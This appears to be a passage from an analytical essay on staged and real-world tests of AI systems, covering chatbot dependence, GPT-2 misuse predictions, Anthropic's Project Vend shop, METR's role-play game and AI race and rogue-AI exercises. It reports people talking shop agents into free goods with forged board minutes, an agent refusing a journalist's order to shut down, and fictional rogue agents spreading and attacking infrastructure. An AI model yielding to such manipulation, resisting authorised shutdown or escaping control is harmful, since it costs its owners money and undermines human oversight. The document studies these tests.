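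Dependence also seems concentrated in people who were already vulnerable. In the ChatGPT trial, people who had used companion chatbots before became more dependent than others, and those with a stronger tendency to become attached to people became lonelier. A participant quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Someone in that position is unlikely to sign up for an evening workshop with strangers, and would have company there if they did.

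Unlike a prop, a companion also changes as it learns about its user, though it is less certain how much this matters. Kirk and colleagues gave some chatbots a memory of earlier conversations, which made little difference to attachment over four weeks. But four weeks may be too short to test this. Replika's users and the defenders of GPT-4o had often spent many months with one companion when they objected that its replacement was a stranger.

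### How far researchers may go

No ethics board should allow the direct experiment, which would give half of a group of lonely teenagers a chatbot built to hold their attention and wait to see what happened. The trials that boards do allow keep sessions short, exclude children, monitor participants and offer them sources of help. These precautions are right, but they also make the worst outcomes less likely to appear, so a well-run trial will tend to underestimate severe harm. A company should not present a mild result as proof that its product is safe for everyone.

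The limit also applies to companies, even though they can experiment on users without recruiting anyone. Phang and colleagues write that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and opt in to it. That rule is sound, but users who opt in may differ from those most at risk.

Some experiments avoid the problem because the researchers expect the change they make to help participants. They can take the chatbot away, as Zhao and colleagues did, or give some existing users a protective feature, such as a time limit or a chatbot that encourages them to call a friend. Everyone else keeps the product they had already chosen. If the feature reduces loneliness or makes stopping easier, the original design was doing some harm, and the experiment has shown this without exposing anyone to more of it.

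An enactment could still be useful when a product changes or ends. Before retiring a model, a company could ask some long-standing users to go without it for a week, with the option of getting it back at any time, and interview them every day. Only the ending would be staged, since these users would already be attached to the model. A trial with a few dozen volunteers from among its heaviest users might have taught OpenAI what it learned from the protests in August 2025.

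## Misuse of language models: expert predictions in 2019 and an AI-run shop in 2025

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. It held back the full version because it expected people to misuse it. Its staff had predicted the kinds of misuse by thinking through how people might use the model. In 2025 Anthropic, a rival company, found another kind of misuse by having a version of its Claude model run an office shop while Anthropic employees tried to cheat it.

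### Four predictions about GPT-2

GPT-2 was a weak model by later standards. It usually took a few tries to get a good passage out of it, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. Even so, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four ways in which people might misuse such a system:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- mass-producing abusive or fake posts for social media
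- mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money

The company added that there might be other uses it could not yet anticipate. It attached no dates or probabilities to the four.

OpenAI then published GPT-2 in stages, so that it could see what people did with each version before releasing a larger one. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. OpenAI said in August that malicious use of the third version could change its plan for the last one, which had 1.5 billion.

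OpenAI gave four universities early access to GPT-2. Two of them studied bias in its writing and ways to detect text it had written. The other two studied misuse, and Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe their findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. At Cornell, Kreps and McCain had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* story, picked the most readable results and asked people whether they were credible. People accepted stories from the 355-million-parameter version about 66 percent of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was about 75 percent, much the same as for the real article. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall. In a second study without hand-picking, the largest version was only a little better than the next largest. At the Middlebury Institute, researchers trained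 GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, and it soon produced text consistent with each ideology.

These studies showed what GPT-2 could do for someone who wanted to misuse it, but not whether anyone did. To find out, OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who seemed to lack the skill to do it, and the talk had declined by mid-May as press attention faded. It found no direct misuse and only a few explicit plans. Solaiman and colleagues admit they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and they knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2. In November OpenAI released the full model.

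No visible flood of GPT-2 fakes followed. OpenAI's precaution, a nine-month delay, can't explain why little happened once anyone could download the full model. Even before then, a group at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. A more likely explanation is that GPT-2 wasn't good enough. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages from a language model without a lot of human supervision. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later described the company's approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution".

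Solaiman and colleagues made a better prediction about access. They expected that somebody would eventually offer text generation through an easy-to-use public service and that this would let unskilled people misuse it, but they could not say when. Seven months later, OpenAI itself opened such a service for GPT-3.

### What GPT-3's users did

GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could watch for misuse directly instead of reading forums. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model for many purposes besides disinformation. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had expected others to be less common. Its two examples are spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

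The 2019 list included spam, so OpenAI had foreseen this kind of misuse but underestimated its importance. The list did not include racist role-play. The 2019 team had mostly considered people who wanted to deceive or harass an audience, and someone acting out a racist fantasy with a chatbot may have no audience. The team knew about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that users had quickly taught to post offensive messages. They treated Tay mainly as a lesson about people tampering with a model's training data, though they added that future products would have to account for malicious users.

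OpenAI built its first defences around the wrong priorities. Its rules and detection systems focused on misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a model that wrote code. It also limited how much text GPT-3 would produce at once, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to think short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

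OpenAI's 2022 account gave no breakdown of its hundreds of cases, and it could count only the people OpenAI caught. A competent state propagandist is harder to catch than someone advertising miracle pills, so influence operations may have been more common than they looked. OpenAI also concluded that deployment had taught it "far more than would have been possible through research alone". The company sells access to its models, so it had an interest in reaching that conclusion. The conclusion is probably true of GPT-3 anyway, but learning about misuse from deployment means that people are harmed before the evidence is available.

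### Threat reports in 2025

By 2025 the large AI companies were regularly publishing reports on the accounts they had banned. In October OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including covert influence campaigns, scams and hacking groups. It judged that most were using AI to speed up old methods. Anthropic reported in August that one criminal had used its coding agent in a data theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, and that North Koreans were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false identities. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few, with the AI doing most of the work.

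| Misuse | OpenAI's 2019 list | OpenAI's 2022 account | Company reports in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading articles and fake posts | Named | Expected, and the first focus of its defences | Covert influence campaigns |
| Spam and scams | Named | Medical spam, which had seemed a smaller risk | Organised scams |
| Impersonation | Named | Not mentioned | Job applicants with false identities |
| Racist role-play | Not named | Found | Not a main subject |
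| Hacking | Not named | Expected from Codex | Break-ins and extortion, partly by AI agents |

The 2019 list looks better after six years than it did after three. Its largest omission is hacking, because GPT-2 could only write text, while the agents of 2025 could run programs. People who predict misuse from what the current system can do will tend to miss harms that need a different ability, such as the sexual images that users made with Grok.

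Company reports also largely miss people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, because the reports cover misuse of the company's own service.

### A shop in the lunchroom

In all these cases someone used AI to harm other people. Once an AI agent controls money, people can also exploit the agent at its owner's expense. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company learned, more or less by accident, that this was easy.

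For about a month in the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic partnered with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, write notes to itself, set prices, chat with customers over Slack, and email wholesalers and the people who restocked the shelves.

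Those emails went to staff at Andon Labs, who played the wholesaler. Claudius's instructions did not mention this. The setup reversed a Wizard of Oz test, because the AI was real and hidden humans played the outside world. An AI that could run a business unaided did not yet exist.

The customers were Anthropic employees, who tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it was much worse at refusing discounts. Employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, then used those codes to persuade it to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee's joking request for a tungsten cube started a craze for heavy metal objects, which Claudius priced without checking what they cost. Buying a large batch of them caused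 the shop's biggest loss.

An employee pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense when 99 percent of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also lost money through mistakes that no customer had talked it into. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it promised only to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

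In the strangest episode, nobody was trying to trick Claudius. On 31 March it described a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal only after recording an imaginary meeting in which security told it the whole thing was an April Fool's joke.

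Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this episode. It notes that parts of the set-up were misleading, because Claudius was using Slack when its instructions said email. A list of risks written in advance probably wouldn't have included an AI shopkeeper that acted as if it owned a blazer. The episode counts as a discovery, but a single case can't show how often this would happen.

### A better model and a tougher crowd

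In the second phase, which Anthropic described that December in *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It now had software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what its stock had cost, and could take payment before ordering an item. Anthropic also told it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which was one of the most useful changes. The business grew to include machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and it no longer lost money in most weeks.

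Claudius also got an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash denied more than 100 requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared blind spots.

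The staff then tried new tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents supported the idea until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One employee convinced Claudius, with no evidence, that an entire department had voted on the chief executive's name, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had been elected to run the business.

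By then Anthropic's employees were losing interest. They had been testing Claudius for months, and an AI-run shop had become an ordinary part of the office. This makes the shop's improved financial results hard to interpret, because it had a better model and better tools but also fewer people trying to exploit it.

A test elsewhere helps to separate the two explanations. In November 2025 Anthropic installed Claudius in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* for three weeks. Joanna Stern's article, republished by To Vima, reports that the first version was strict while only a few colleagues could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. Over more than 140 messages, one persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another invented a company rule against charging, and all prices went to zero. Claudius also approved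 a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

After a week Anthropic switched to the newer version, with Seymour Cash in charge. It held out for a while, but then a reporter produced forged board minutes suspending Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Cash accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the conversations may have grown too long for the model to keep track of. The shop's profits at Anthropic had evidently depended a good deal on its customers no longer attacking it.

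By June 2026 the same trick had failed on a newer agent. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. It refused to order firearms or marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But it lost track of orders when dozens of requests arrived together, recorded purchases it had not made and bought everything in a rush the night before. It also refused when a journalist told it to shut down and return control to a human. That was reasonable if the journalist had no authority over it, but a test should also check that someone with authority can stop the agent.

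### Whether office pranksters resemble fraudsters

Anthropic says that its employees are "not entirely typical customers", but they differed from ordinary customers more than that suggests. They knew how language models work, they were using their employer's shop, and nobody would punish them for cheating it. A thief would worry about the police and would not steal in a channel that colleagues could read.

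An agent that withstands expert employees may still be unsafe with other people. The journalists in the newsroom had no special technical knowledge, yet they did more damage in three weeks than the employees had, mostly through persistence and a good story. Their forged board minutes worked much like the faked video call at Arup, because in both cases somebody with authority appeared to have given approval. Playful attackers can therefore find the kinds of deception that criminals use, and in this case the losses were some snacks and a games console.

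Anthropic's attackers are a poor guide to what criminals would do with the weakness. A joker wants one tungsten cube and loses interest after a few months, while criminals repeat what works on every similar agent they can reach, for as long as it makes money. The attackers began by asking for funny things, which may be why the record often mentions cubes and fish but contains little about stolen payment cards or customers who dispute a charge after receiving the goods.

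The setup also excluded some common ways to defraud a small business. Andon Labs played an honest wholesaler, so Claudius never received a false invoice or paid for goods that did not arrive. Anthropic could have included these crimes cheaply by hiring a few fraud investigators to play dishonest suppliers.

### Customers of AI-run shops in 2026

Andon Labs has since opened businesses to the public. In April 2026 it started Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna had $100,000 to spend. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Luna controlled stock, prices and opening hours, and chose its two human workers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona a café in Stockholm, a budget and full authority over operations.

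Little is known about their customers, but they don't seem to behave much like the newsroom. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes one man who came to Andon Market to test its limits. He tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie and find out the shop's profit margins, without success. Other visitors came out of curiosity or walked in without knowing that an AI was in charge. When Luna overheard that a reporter was present, a message about it appeared on the shop's touchscreen, and the man realised that Luna was listening to them. An office test could not easily have produced this reaction, because Anthropic's staff had chosen to type to Claudius.

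Five months later, the problem was a lack of customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon and had to order a drink from Luna by telephone while a human clerk stood at the counter. The $100,000 was down to $60,000. Luna was losing money on running costs and unwanted stock without anyone tricking it.

The small amount of reported misuse has at least two possible explanations, and the evidence from the 2026 shops can't distinguish between them. Strangers who pay with a bank card beside a human clerk may behave better than colleagues on a chat channel. Or the newer models may be harder to fool, as Vendo's handling of the forged letter suggests. Neither explanation is reassuring about an online agent that has no clerk and that anonymous people can contact thousands of times.

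The clearest misconduct came from an employee. In August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder. The worker had also charged snacks to the shop's credit card, according to an account quoted by Slashdot. Another clerk said he sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to avoid leaving the shop floor, and described the job as almost running the shop himself while an AI kept a checklist. Project Vend had no employees of this kind, so it could not show how people behave when an AI is their boss.

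### Scoring the list and the shop

| What each approach suggested | What happened later | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 list: people would use GPT-2 for its four named purposes | OpenAI found no direct misuse before the full release, and no visible wave followed | False alarm for GPT-2 |
| 2019 list: people would use later models for them | Companies had reported all four by 2025 | Hit |
| 2019 list: no mention of racist role-play or hacking | Both appeared within six years | Miss |
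| Project Vend: people can talk an agent into free goods | Journalists did so in November 2025; a customer failed in 2026 | Hit, but unproven for the public |
| Project Vend: agents buy badly and forget their own decisions | Luna forgot its policy, and Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove | Hit |
| Project Vend: an agent may take itself for a person | None of the accounts of the later shops describes a repeat | Unconfirmed |
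| Project Vend: no test of workers or suppliers | A worker misused the shop's card | Miss |

The egg story comes from Andon Labs' own account, which Willison (2026) quotes. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and the baristas put its worst purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

The score for the 2019 list depends heavily on the deadline. If the four uses count as predictions about GPT-2, none came true. If they count as predictions about language models up to 2025, all four came true, and the list included four of the six kinds of misuse counted here. A company deciding whether to withhold one model needs the first score, while a government preparing for the next decade would find the second more useful.

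Project Vend's successful predictions also deserve less weight because Andon Labs ran the later businesses too, often with Claude models. Similar failures may partly reflect the same software, and they do not show that every AI shopkeeper would fail in this way.

Project Vend led more directly to useful changes than the 2019 list did. Anthropic saw Claudius quote prices below cost, then gave it the cost of its stock and made it check before quoting. The 2019 list led OpenAI to limit the length of GPT-3's answers, which barely affected misuse. This is partly because Anthropic had one shop to fix, while OpenAI had to guess about everyone who might use its models. Anthropic could also see exactly how each trick had worked, whereas OpenAI's staff had only a list of bad outcomes and had to imagine how people would cause them.

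## Researchers and officials who pretend to have stronger AI

Claudius could surprise Anthropic because a real model was running the shop. In METR's game, three employees typed instructions to imaginary agents and carried on as if the agents had followed them, with no AI taking part.

### The rules of METR's game

METR measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the AI succeeds at it half the time. Kwa puts the best systems of February 2026 at about 12 hours. In the game, METR's staff had agents with a horizon of about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, while the rest of the world still had February's AI. METR expected real agents to reach 200 hours between February and August 2027, so nobody can yet compare the game with the real use of agents that capable.

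Kwa, as game master, fixed most of the agents' abilities in advance:

- If it was easy to check whether a task had been a success, the agents had a 50 percent chance of completing 200 hours' worth of human work and an 80 percent chance of completing 40 hours' worth.
- If success was a matter of judgement, Kwa decided how well they had done.
- They wrote as well as a new METR employee, provided they had the relevant background.
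- They worked twice as fast as the fast version of Claude Opus 4.6, and METR could afford to run them at that speed.

One manager and two researchers played. Each turn stood for half a working day and took 15 minutes. The players spent five minutes telling each other their plans and ten filling in the spreadsheet hour by hour. At the end of each pretend day, they gave the agents work for the night. They completed four turns in two hours, but spent only about 40 minutes on pretend work because choosing goals and a long discussion at the end took up much of the time.

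### Where the work piled up

Nate Rush, one of the players, spent the first pretend day telling his agents how to improve METR's systems for handling human data. On the second day, he was fully occupied with understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. Kwa had seen similar problems in two earlier single-player trial games. Agents carried out an idea as soon as somebody had it, so people spent their time understanding the results or, when a task was near the limit of the agents' ability, checking for mistakes.

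Setting priorities also became harder. If agents can carry out ideas almost as fast as a person can describe them, there is little reason to try only the best one, but a researcher who tries three at once has to keep track of all three. Overnight, the agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work, but only on a task with a clear measure of success, so the players had to plan their projects so that such a task was ready each evening.

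Tom Cunningham, another player, wrote down goals and commented on drafts, and was soon waiting for experiments and other people's feedback. He compared himself to the head of a university lab, who reviews other people's work and may not have time to follow the details. He thought agents could shorten the wait by predicting what colleagues would say about a draft. He also expected junior staff to struggle, because the work left for people depended on experience.

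After the game, Kwa sketched a future METR research project that would take about 42 days, including only about eight hours of work by agents. The rest would go on people's own work, running experiments and waiting, including ten days for an AI company to give access to an unreleased model and 14 for it to review the findings. The sketch is probably the game's most useful result, because METR could start negotiating shorter reviews now. But the game covered only two days, so the players' estimates of how much faster they worked leave out the longest waits.

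### From three impressions to a formula

Most of the players thought they had worked three to five times as fast as they could with February's AI, getting through one to two weeks of work in two days. Kwa used the lower figure to guess how output grows with the time horizon. Suppose that the speed-up is proportional to the horizon raised to some power *a*. The imaginary agents had about 17 times the horizon of the real ones (200 ÷ 12), and the gain was threefold, so:

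17^*a* = 3, which gives *a* = ln 3 / ln 17 = 1.099 / 2.833 ≈ 0.39

On this formula, doubling the horizon makes people about 1.3 times as fast.

Kwa warned against putting much weight on the threefold figure, since the players may have been too optimistic and other teams would get different results. The formula is even less certain than the figure. If the gain was fivefold instead of threefold, *a* is ln 5 / ln 17, or about 0.57, and another 17-fold increase in the horizon would make people 25 times as fast as in February 2026 instead of nine times.

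The shape of the curve is also an assumption, because many curves pass through the starting point and the one other point the game supplied. If each doubling of the horizon added a fixed amount to people's speed instead of multiplying it, the second 17-fold increase would make them five times as fast, not nine.

The threefold gain was an opinion about work that nobody had done. It came from three colleagues who had enjoyed the game, two of whom rated it nine out of ten and the third 11. METR has criticised similar evidence from Anthropic. Reviewing one of the company's risk reports, METR (2026) said that a staff survey on AI use was weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging such effects accurately. Those objections apply at least as strongly to the opinions of three players.

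### Expected and measured speed

METR had already measured how wrong such impressions can be. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and it randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with it (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent longer). According to Dubach (2026), they still believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster.

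The tasks therefore took about 57 percent longer than the programmers had expected (1.19 ÷ 0.76). If the players in METR's game were wrong by the same proportion, their gain of three to five times would be about two to three times. There is no reason to expect the same error, because the programmers were using real tools that they could have timed, while the players were imagining theirs. But even with direct experience, the programmers thought the tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down.

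Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals include zero. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 12 percent gain on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 percent overall.

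METR thinks these figures are too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial in case they had to do them without it. One completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR noticed this reluctance by accident, in a trial designed to measure speed. Preferring the faster tool may be sensible, but the reluctance also looks like an early stage of dependence. Kwa's published account of the game does not discuss whether staff would lose the ability or willingness to work without their agents.

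A survey of technical workers gives another reason to discount the game's estimate. Workers in METR (2026) reported a median speedup of three times from AI, but said their work was worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much. The difference makes sense if agents let people carry out their second- and third-best ideas, as Kwa's players did. The workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 and would multiply it by 2.5 by March 2027, a further gain of only a quarter, much less than the players' three to five times. The two groups were not imagining the same tools, and the players were estimating work done rather than value, but a manager planning staffing should probably use the workers' lower figure.

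### Faster research at the AI companies

By late 2026 there was stronger evidence that AI speeds up research, although none of it measures what the players estimated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the process of running a finished model.

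These figures cast doubt on the rules of METR's game. An agent that completes about half of the tasks lasting two to four hours has, in effect, a time horizon of a few hours in OpenAI's daily work. Kwa credited the best systems of February with 12 hours. The two numbers come from different tasks, but they suggest that agents do much worse at real work than at standard tests, so a 200-hour agent might be far less useful than it sounds. Kwa allowed for this by personally deciding the results of messy tasks, so one person's guess determined much of the outcome. The game also assumed that METR could pay for the agents. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

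Kwa later tried to estimate the speed-up from real data. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

From August to October, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI, gives the main results in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On a combined index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Other analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current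 acceleration. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the team's reasoning.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This seems to contradict the game, whose players met bottlenecks almost at once, but some of METR's delays are specific to METR, which has to wait for AI companies to grant access and review its findings. Anthropic can test its own models whenever it likes. The game's bottlenecks may therefore be a good guide to how an outside evaluator will work, but not to how quickly AI will advance. Kwa suggested a separate version of the game about AI research, which would have been the right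 way to study the speed of AI progress.

METR also asked forecasters about acceleration directly in an August 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Eight AI experts gave a median 20 percent chance that AI would advance three times as fast as in 2018–2024 for some two-year period before 2029. Ten superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave a median of 8 percent. The researchers then asked both groups to suppose that AI did better than people at month-long research projects, which is close to the game's 200 hours of work. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5 percent, while the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent. These figures are rough because the study had only 18 participants, but the forecasts have probabilities and a deadline, so anyone can check them in 2029. The game could easily have included a similar forecast by having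 each player write down how long a particular METR project would take in 2027.

### A race between four teams

Other games are about how governments and companies would behave. Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form role-play about a race to build very powerful AI, and its designers gave it fixed rules the following year. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players.

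Four teams represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two actions of any kind, such as passing a law or hacking a rival, and divides its research effort among projects on a chart of AI technologies. The teams choose without seeing one another's decisions, and they can keep some of their own secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The chart ends at "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

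Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort the recurring patterns they remember into 12 groups. The table compares the main ones with events after the last of the 43 games.

| Pattern in the games | What has happened since July 2024 | Seen? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and companies steal AI secrets | An American jury convicted a former Google engineer of doing so in January 2026 | Yes |
| Companies race one another and compete for researchers | In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers over $100 million | Yes |
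| A change from a Democratic to a Republican president upsets AI policy | Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day, in January 2025 | Yes |
| The American government and companies clash over autonomous weapons | The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out publicly over this in February 2026 | Yes |
| Governments act late | The EU banned "nudification" apps about nine years after the first deepfakes | Yes |
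| Cutting off chips slows AI but does not stop it | Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models despite American limits on chip exports | Partly |
| China uses force against Taiwan, often over chips | Military exercises, but no blockade or invasion | No |
| Governments take over AI companies | No government has nationalised a leading one | No |
| The side that is losing attacks the leader | No known case | No |
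| Somebody secretly breaks an agreement to slow down | No such agreement exists | Cannot tell |

The five items on the list that have clearly happened are weak evidence of foresight. The facilitators drew up the list in 2024, after prosecutors had charged the Google engineer and when the competition for researchers was well known in the industry. It would be stronger evidence if the players had written it in 2020. The facilitators had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper mostly uses "often" or "usually" instead of counts.

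The game's rules also produced some of the patterns. The designers write that they built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted first, and they then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. They concluded that nationalisation was easier in China than in America, but the facilitators made American teams pass extra tests before nationalising anything. The finding that China behaved more consistently and responsibly than the United States shows what the players think of China, and the games were played mostly in Britain, America and other Western countries.

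The players' own choices are more informative. Teams playing a Chinese company and the Chinese government spent most of their turns working together without being told to. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. In almost every game, the facilitator also offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team did, even though many players knew and cared about AI safety.

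This result is striking, but a player who refuses to wait loses nothing if the dice go wrong. The game also has conditions for winning and ends after a few turns, so waiting near the end may look pointless. Real companies have sometimes held back, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, though that model was far weaker and OpenAI lost little by waiting. The games show that knowing about a danger is not enough to make people stop when a rival is close behind, but they can't show how often a chief executive would make the same choice.

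### Officials and a rogue AI

RAND, a research organisation that often advises the American government, runs the governmental version of these games, the Day After AGI exercises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario in 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

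In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

Participants found that their best response depended on who was behind the attack. They would treat a Chinese attack as an act of war and prepare to deter China elsewhere, but they would need China's help to lock down networks against a rogue AI. They could not do both, so they asked for a way to identify the source of an AI attack quickly and a channel to Beijing set up in advance. They also looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

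The scenario was set in late 2025 or early 2026, and no such attack occurred then. This does not make it a false alarm, because RAND was rehearsing for an attack, not predicting one. Participants noted that most people who could analyse a hostile AI work for private companies. That concern proved relevant in 2025, when Chinese state hackers used Claude and Anthropic itself reported the campaign and who was behind it. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in one session. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, so most sessions tested how researchers think officials would respond.

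### An AI with no abilities of its own

In each of these games, the organisers decided what the AI could do. Kwa set its success rates, the designers of Intelligence Rising drew the chart of technologies, and RAND's briefers announced that rogue agents were to blame. The players could learn a good deal about their own responses but very little about the AI. When RAND's participants wanted to understand the rogue agents' motives, they had nothing to study, because the scenario described them only as unknown.

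When a hidden typist plays a speech recogniser, users see words on a screen, including wrong ones. Players in METR's game had no agent output to read. They concluded that people would spend much of their time checking agents' work, but because they checked none themselves, they couldn't learn how long checking takes or which mistakes they would miss. The rules also covered agents that succeed or fail, but not agents that hide a failure or misunderstand their situation. A game master would be unlikely to invent, for example, an AI shopkeeper that claims to be wearing a blue blazer.

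METR could fix part of this without much effort. Before the next game, a few colleagues working with real agents could spend several weeks on a project and deliberately leave some errors in it. A player would receive the project in the morning as if agents had done it overnight, and Kwa could time the checking and count the errors the player missed. The errors would still come from today's agents and the people who planted them, but the player would be doing the checking that, according to the game, will take up most of the day.

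Varying the AI's abilities between games would also help. Kwa has suggested a version with a 50-hour horizon, to prepare METR for the following few months. If the players ran short of feedback at both 50 and 200 hours, METR could start arranging faster reviews without knowing which kind of agent it will have.

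## What small staged tests cannot detect, and whether simulated users help

Three people played METR's game, and 18 parents, by the larger of two counts, took part in the foam-board house test. Groups this small can reveal reactions that many people share, such as parents' dislike of a house that asks neighbours for favours. They seldom reveal behaviour that few people engage in, which includes most misuse.

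### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Suppose that a share *p* of a product's users would do something harmful with it, such as spy on a partner through a smart home, and that a researcher picks *n* users at random. Each participant has a chance of 1 − *p* of not being such a person. The chance that none of them is one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

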